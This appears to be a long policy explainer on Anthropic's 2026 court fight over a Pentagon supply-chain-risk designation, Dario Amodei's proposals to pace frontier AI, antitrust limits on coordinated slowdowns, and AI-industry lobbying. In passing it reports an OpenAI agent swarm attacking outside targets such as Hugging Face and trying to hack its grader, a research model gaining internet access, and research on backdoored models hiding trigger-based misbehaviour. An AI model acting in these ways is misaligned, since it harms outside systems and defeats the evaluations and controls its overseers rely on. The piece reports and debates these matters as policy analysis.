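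None of this shows that Anthropic's terms harmed a mission. The government had a strong reason to produce such evidence, and courts can receive classified evidence in private. But the District Court found that officials had identified no basis for believing that Anthropic had interfered with operations or planned to. The prohibited uses also seem to have been hypothetical. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in this year's conflict with Iran but said that humans made the final decisions.

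The government gave up capability when it ordered Claude's removal. Hegseth had praised the model's "exquisite capabilities", and contractors had to rebuild products that relied on it. Nobody has published a figure for how much the armed forces lost, and switching to OpenAI or Google may have made up for much of it. The government's later conduct suggests that officials still wanted the technology. In April, news reports cited by the court said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. By May, the administration was defending the designation in court while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

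### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. One, section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

The other law, passed in 2018, is broader. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law on 25 September by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that words such as "sabotage" elsewhere in the definition limited it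 to deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own statements describe different threats.

The courts also considered different technical risks. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government gave up that claim in California, because a deployed model doesn't change and Anthropic can't access it. The remaining fear was that Anthropic would build hidden limits into the next version. Judge Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic shapes every version through training and that the military can't rely on old models forever.

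The appeals court had a point, because tests can miss hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, and that safety training may fail to remove this behaviour. But this is true of any lab's model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, which left the Pentagon's distrust of the company as the only concern specific to Anthropic.

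The rulings are hard to reconcile on motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this because it tied the designation to whether Anthropic accepted the term. Judge Lin relied on what officials wrote afterwards. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memo as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Both courts may be partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from using it for unrelated work, such as a boot supplier writing advertisements.

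Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies can still use it too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

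### Who decides what the military may do

The Pentagon's argument is about democracy as much as defence. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, but they did not elect Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, complained that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with other convictions refused to let its model help defend Taiwan.

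The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish the company. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. A government that can choose among four suppliers doesn't lose control of its army when one of them refuses a contract term. It would be different if only one lab had a model good enough for the job, but then it would have been more honest to invoke the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth also threatened to do.

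On weapons, Anthropic mainly replied that Claude was not reliable enough. Suppose an autonomous system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile. It recognises 95 per cent of the hostile vehicles and mistakes only 1 per cent of the others for hostile ones. It would attack 19 hostile vehicles and about 100 harmless ones. A person checking each target might catch most of the mistakes, but a fully autonomous weapon operates without one. These errors would also endanger American troops, so the limit could protect the military as well as civilians.

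The Pentagon could answer that it routinely tests weapons and does not want to endanger its own soldiers. That is fair, and the reliability argument will weaken as models improve. The argument also gives less support to Anthropic's other limit, on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he worried more that it would be too effective. AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life in ways that existing law "was not written to address". This is an objection to the law, and the Pentagon is right that changing the law is Congress's job.

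Other companies worry about what the Pentagon could do to them. Before Judge Lin suspended the measures in March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It did not lose that much, and its sales grew quickly, though mostly while Judge Lin's injunction protected it. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

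The effect on other suppliers may be more important. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade groups for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supported the government. The count partly reflects who is good at organising briefs, but some came from unexpected supporters. One was from retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services. Another was from trade associations that include the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents OpenAI and Google, both of which stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

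So far there is little sign that suppliers are leaving. OpenAI, Google and xAI all took the Pentagon's business, and Anthropic is still fighting to regain its share. If the designation does harm the supply base, it will probably do so by deterring smaller technology companies from ever bidding for defence work, and no one will be able to count how many.

### Amodei's proposals for law

In his June essay, Amodei accepted that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies and gave the defence of Ukraine as an example. He asked for three limits in law, two on the weapons and one on surveillance. (He also wanted anyone facing government action to have access to AI as good as the government's.)

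He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including for the police. This would do little harm to national security, since the armed forces rarely fight at home. But some defensive guns already fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. A carelessly written ban could stop an army base from protecting itself against a swarm of drones, so the law would need an exception for weapons that attack only other machines.

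For autonomous weapons in general, he wants accountability to courts, legislation and senior officers. A judge or legal panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. He fears that a drone army could carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse.

An off switch is hard to build because it needs a communications link, which enemies can jam. If the weapon stops when it loses contact, enemies can disable it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, the judge can't shut it off. Training the weapon to obey the right people avoids the need for a link but depends on the kind of reliability that Anthropic told the Pentagon Claude lacked. Of the three proposals, the off switch could weaken American forces the most if legislators got the details wrong. A rule that applied at the start of a mission, when the link still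 worked, would weaken them less.

Amodei's third proposal would stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance. Police usually need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and had searched the American portion five times in two and a half years. The idea of banning such purchases long predates Anthropic's dispute. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to do so, 219 to 199, with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. That is a real drawback, though Congress could reduce it by restricting what brokers may sell to anyone.

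Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these laws because it has already turned down the kind of work they would ban. A ban would take revenue from competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing. It is unclear how hard Anthropic is pushing for one. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found that the company disclosed lobbying on Defense Department procurement in the second quarter of 2026, but such filings name only the subject, so they don't show what the company asked for.

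If Congress set the limits by law, that would at least address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives setting them. A future Congress could lift the limits, and the military would no longer have to check each supplier's contract to find out what it was allowed to do.

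## The call to slow AI development together, and the antitrust question

Anthropic could limit military use of its models through its own contracts, but no company can set the pace of an industry that way. In September 2026 Amodei asked the other frontier labs to slow down with Anthropic, and asked Washington to make it legal for them to coordinate the slowdown. Critics who had accused the company of regulatory capture now said it wanted to form a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit what they sell.

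### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei saw little point in the slowdown proposed in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or break into anything, and safety researchers would have learned little from the extra months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was the speed of AI progress, which he thought had increased drastically since about the summer. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. The end point of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human guidance.

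The other was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

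He proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because it might otherwise be illegal.
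3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately committed to giving the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within a day, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted, "Dario is right."

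Pacing is milder than a pause because labs would keep training models. They would take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would verify that they had. Even so, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is a long time at the current pace of progress. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

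### A speed limit for self-improving AI

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- a risk assessment whenever a lab begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
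- mandatory testing by government agencies or evaluators they license, with a power to block releases and also internal training and use;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier lab;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This is much stronger than the draft bill that leaked in October. It also goes further than Anthropic's June framework, because a government could step in before a lab had a product to sell.

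For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a lab may not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying this itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to research better ones.

A two-week wait would barely slow labs at today's pace. If each model helps to build the next and a generation takes four months, the wait cuts the number of generations from about 3.0 a year to 2.7. But if self-improvement sped up until a generation took one week, the same wait would cut the number from 52 a year to 17, and it could never exceed 26 however fast the AI became. The rule would therefore slow labs most in the situation Amodei fears. Its weak points are that a lab can keep using the previous model during the wait, and that someone has to decide which models are capable enough to count.

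The fifth principle most resembles a cartel's quota. Its effect on competition depends on whether the law would limit how fast each lab improves or set one ceiling for all labs, which Amodei's wording leaves open. Suppose one lab's best model scores 100 on some measure and its rival's scores 90. If the law lets each lab improve by 10 per cent a year, they reach 110 and 99 after one year, and the rival never catches up. If the law only forbids anyone to pass 110, the rival can catch up within the year. Limiting the rate of improvement would therefore protect whichever lab was ahead when the law began, which in late 2026 might well be Anthropic.

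Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but a public affairs professor told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed.

### Why an agreement to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, which is called the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts will not consider any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause would look much like a limit on output,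 since rival companies would be promising one another to hold back new models.

A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

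Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the companies. But a lab's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation that could come before such a ruling. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and hardly any legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk is moderate. If they promise one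 another to stop, the risk is high. This is a problem for Amodei because the features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the companies have made an illegal agreement.

Antitrust officials have reason to be wary when companies cooperate to address a public danger. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on air pollution to delay devices that would have reduced it. The companies settled without admitting this.

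### Two firms wait and a third does not

Suppose companies A and B each have a powerful new model ready to release on 1 January, and company C will have an equally powerful one on 1 May. A and B agree to wait until 1 July so they can make their models safer, but C doesn't join them.

| Who waits until 1 July | When the public first gets a model this powerful | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 January | None |
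| A alone | 1 January | None |
| A and B | 1 May | Four months |
| A, B and C | 1 July | Six months |

A and B give up six months of sales but delay the technology by only four months. In May and June, C has the best model on the market, and C may be the least careful of the three companies.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the danger. If the new model would be worth an extra $1 billion a month to customers, waiting four months costs them $4 billion. If the safety work done in that time lowers the chance of a $500 billion cyberattack by one percentage point, that work is worth $5 billion, and the public gains $1 billion overall. But a court might never make this comparison, because antitrust law deals with harms and benefits to competition, not with benefits such as preventing a cyberattack.

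A and B might want to wait even if the new models were perfectly safe. As long as neither releases anything, both can keep selling their old models at the old prices and spend less on racing each other. C would end this benefit in May, so A and B would have reason to seek a rule that kept C out or slowed it down. From the outside, an agreement made for safety would look much like one made for profit, and both would work better if C were bound too.

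This is why the combination of an exemption and new regulation alarmed Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Three days after Amodei's first essay, he said that such companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and named no company. His suspicion is sound as a general rule, but it would apply more strongly if Anthropic were asking for rules that applied to companies like C while they were still small.

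A later release date would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it came from agents that OpenAI was still evaluating. To address the dangers Amodei describes, an agreement would have to cover training and internal use, which competitors can't see without inspectors.

### What the labs want and what they can already do

According to Constantin, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks without breaking the law. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" to coordinate a slowdown. The two accounts may describe different requests, or different stages of the same one. The difference matters because permission to restrict output is harder to justify than permission to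 talk about safety. Amodei's second step includes limits on the rate of progress, so he evidently wanted the talks to lead to some kind of agreement.

An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question abroad either. The European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable guidance on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's antitrust chief has doubts about the proposed collaborations. At the same event, a senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about them before deciding whether they were a problem.

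Several routes exist or would need only modest changes.

| Route | What it could cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab slows down by itself | Anything | Competitors need not follow |
| A "business review letter" from the Justice Department, or an FTC advisory opinion | A specific plan that the labs submit in advance | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| A standards organisation | Common tests and safety practices | A standard that sets release dates looks like an output limit |
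| A safe harbour like the one for sharing cybersecurity information | Warnings about dangerous capabilities | Congress must act, and a warning is not a delay |
| A law that requires every lab to slow down | The delay itself | Congress must act |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, shared warnings, and pooled resources. Joint testing and shared warnings don't restrict anyone's output and should usually be lawful already, but cautious lawyers may advise against them anyway. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, who works at a corporate law firm, writes that the labs have more room for joint safety work than people might assume from the argument over a waiver.

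Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies. The agencies can reply quickly when they choose to. In 2020 they promised to answer companies' questions about joint work on Covid within a week. The Chamber lobbies for big companies and published only a selection of anonymous answers, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition to an exemption for some of those companies.

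Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The labs are also free to lobby for one together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. So the labs need an antitrust exemption only to set the pace of AI development by private agreement. They would largely avoid the antitrust problem if Congress set the pace, as Amodei proposed in November.

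### Critics from two directions

In the September post where he told the labs to "stop pretending" they needed an antitrust exemption, Sacks also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers dislike models that do unauthorised things. After the Hugging Face incident, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes this argument with approval.

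If Sacks is right, the market will produce some caution without any waiver, and events in the following weeks partly support him. He was less fair in accusing the labs of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Amodei explicitly rejects this in his November essay, writing that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He wrote this after Sacks's post and may have been partly responding to it.

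Other critics think the government should do more and distrust the exemption just as much. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption "a ruse". They would structure the labs' safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them when they become inconvenient. He notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He would prefer the FTC to enforce the law against AI companies more aggressively.

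Karpf is most persuasive on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's staff, does the same work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that a comparable salary would have to come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Sacks, who agrees with Karpf about little else, also doubts METR's independence.

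The pay problem is real, but supervision may work despite it. Bank examiners also earn less than bankers, and some move to banks, yet bank supervision still works because examiners have legal authority. In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at the other labs, and by November he wanted a statute that covered everyone. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". These positions answer much of Karpf's case against voluntary monitoring. Karpf's suspicion that Amodei backs only rules that favour Anthropic fits some of the five principles better than others. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so requiring them would mostly burden its competitors, but a waiting period for the most capable models would most burden whichever company leads.

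Mowshowitz supports most of the November proposals and criticises Anthropic for going too fast. The company says it must be near the front to pull other labs towards better practices, but Amodei concedes in the same essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still far from good enough to justify that acceleration.

### Slowing down alone

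The labs respond to calls to stop by arguing that one lab can't achieve much by stopping alone. Anthropic had already argued in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement that Felstead quotes, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but little else. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no lab did. Each could reason that it was more careful than the others and so should keep going.

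The example of A, B and C supports this reasoning for dangers that arise once anyone has released a sufficiently powerful model, but it is less convincing for accidents inside a lab. Suppose three labs each have a 4 per cent chance of a disastrous accident in a given year, which makes the chance of at least one accident 11.5 per cent. If one lab halves its own risk by working more slowly, the total falls to 9.7 per cent, even if the others change nothing. So the claim that a lab which slows down alone loses ground without reducing risk is exaggerated. But even if two of the labs eliminated their risk, the third would still leave the public with a 4 per cent risk, which is Amodei's point when he writes that "all it takes is the defection of one company".

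Both leading labs have slowed down unilaterally. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In its November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

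Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs "are rarely more than a few months apart".

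None of these delays needed an antitrust waiver, which supports Sacks's position. They were also short. At METR's doubling rate, the length of task AI can do grows by about 27 per cent in six weeks, compared with eightfold in a year, the minimum Amodei hopes for. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and followed a failure that it had to fix anyway. The episodes suggest that a lab will stop on its own to repair something or to spend a few weeks preparing, but that a lab that stopped for a year would probably lose its customers and many of its researchers.

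### How much lead there is to spend

The strongest objection to slowing down concerns China. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and, according to the Free Beacon, stressed the importance of keeping America's edge. Leavy (2026) praised Trump's instincts in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The Free Beacon's editors wrote that the "global pacing" Amodei wants would give up that edge.

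America's AI lead over China averaged about seven months between 2023 and 2025, and was perhaps five months in hacking ability by September 2026. Suppose the lead is seven months and China keeps up its present speed. If American labs stop completely, China catches up after seven months. If they work at half speed, China catches up after 14 months, during which the labs make seven months' progress. Either way, safety researchers gain seven months. Each month they gain shortens the lead by a month, however much the labs slow down, so the whole lead would provide less than one year of the "year or two" that Amodei wants.

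Chinese labs might also slow down without meaning to, because part of their progress comes from copying American methods and distilling American models. If they lost half a month for every month that American labs gave up, the same lead would let American labs give up 14 months. The true ratio is unknown and might shrink over time, since labs that can no longer copy have more reason to do their own research.

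Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. He would combine regulation at home with stronger controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a block on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better protection for models and trade secrets, and a crackdown on distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions. This answer is coherent, but it depends on export controls slowing China substantially. On a rough model of how computing power drives progress, halving China's supply would add only about three months to a seven-month lead, leaving it still short of a year. The answer also relies on policies that Sacks and Miller consider harmful in themselves, so it can't persuade anyone who shares their view of chip controls.

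A slowdown of one or two years would therefore probably need China's agreement. America would lose its edge by slowing down alone, but an agreement that bound both countries equally would preserve it, so the Free Beacon's editors have this backwards. Their worry makes sense only if China would sign the agreement and then break it.

That makes verification the central difficulty. Felstead reports that Anthropic's conditions are that well-resourced labs in several countries stop on the same terms and that each can check that the others have stopped. The agreement would also have to define what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Inspectors could find the large data centres that frontier training requires, since these are hard to hide. It would be much harder to tell what the chips inside were doing, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and training models.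 To find out, inspectors would need access to the companies' records and software, which are also the companies' most valuable secrets.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. Trained AI models would be harder to monitor this way because they fit on a few hard drives, whereas a missile is large and has to leave by the gate. And if the United States asked China to slow down while tightening chip controls, Beijing might reasonably see the two policies together as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

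In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If Bauschard is right, America could safely give up more of its lead than either Amodei or his critics suppose. But doing so would be a serious mistake if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a lead of a few months might then matter a great deal.

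### The accord and the hotline

The administration called the antitrust request "moat-digging", but it soon adopted part of what Amodei had asked for. On 29 September it announced the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, by Amodei's account, advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

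A voluntary accord does not give the labs the legal protection they had sought. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved it, but without a statute that approval was no defence. Letting evaluators into a lab doesn't restrict output, so that part of the accord should be safe. If the companies used the accord to agree on how fast to release models, states and customers could still sue them.

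The United States also took a small step towards the global coordination that Amodei had put last. In September, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. Either country could use it to warn the other if a swarm of agents got loose, but neither has to slow down or admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree to limit their nuclear missiles until nearly nine years later.

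## What the companies lobby for, and the opposite charge

Many of the requests described so far come from AI companies' public essays, letters and testimony. The companies also lobby in private. Their quarterly federal filings show how much they spend and on which subjects, but not which positions they take.

### Spending on federal lobbying

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025 and about $2.2 million in the first half of 2026. Older technology companies spend more.

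| Company | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.7 million |
| Anthropic | Just over $1 million | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI | At most $1 million | $1.2 million |

Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The OpenAI figure is inferred from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's $1 million in early 2026 was its record at that point.

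Other tallies of the same filings differ. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, puts Google's parent company at $5.3 million for the second quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) counts about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. POGO's method implies about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, compared with $4.5 million in the table, so the trend is more reliable than the dollar totals.

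In 2025, Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying, more than eight times as much as Anthropic (Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*). Nvidia raised its spending nearly eightfold, to $4.9 million, while it was seeking permission to sell chips to China. All organisations reported a total of $5.33 billion, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, so Anthropic's share was about 0.06 per cent.

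Much of Meta's lobbying money has little to do with frontier AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. Anthropic's lobbyists worked mainly on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Anthropic's budget is small, so any unusual influence it has in Washington did not come from outspending everyone else, but the budget is concentrated on the policies its critics complain about.

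### Super PACs on both sides

The companies' owners and executives spend far more on elections. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and related groups for the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman jointly gave another $25 million. The group wants a single federal law that would regulate AI lightly and override state AI laws.

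Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The network consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three allied super PACs, and supports candidates from both parties who want binding rules for frontier labs. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, these gifts were almost 13 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

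Anthropic (2026) says that its gifts pay for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". But a gift with this restriction can still free up a group's other money for elections. Suppose a group has $80 million and plans to spend $30 million of it on education and the rest on elections. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can keep its education budget at $30 million and move $20 million of its other money into elections. Public First had other money to move, since only a quarter of the more than $80 million it had raised by the end of June came from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

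Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, thinks Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for AI laws. If he is right, Anthropic's advocacy partly worked against its own cause by provoking opponents who started with more than twice as much money as the company has since given Public First.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

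The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring AI regulation spent about $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to stop him. Sledge's analysis of federal filings gives a lower total of $21.3 million, probably because it covers only the two main networks. That was 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

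Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. The result was hardly a policy victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

The spending probably didn't decide the result. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. If he is right, the attack made Bores a serious candidate.

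Kovacevich suggested that the money was partly meant as a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show them that anyone who pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry would become a target, and Public First that such people would have help. This influence is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record of why.

### The midterms

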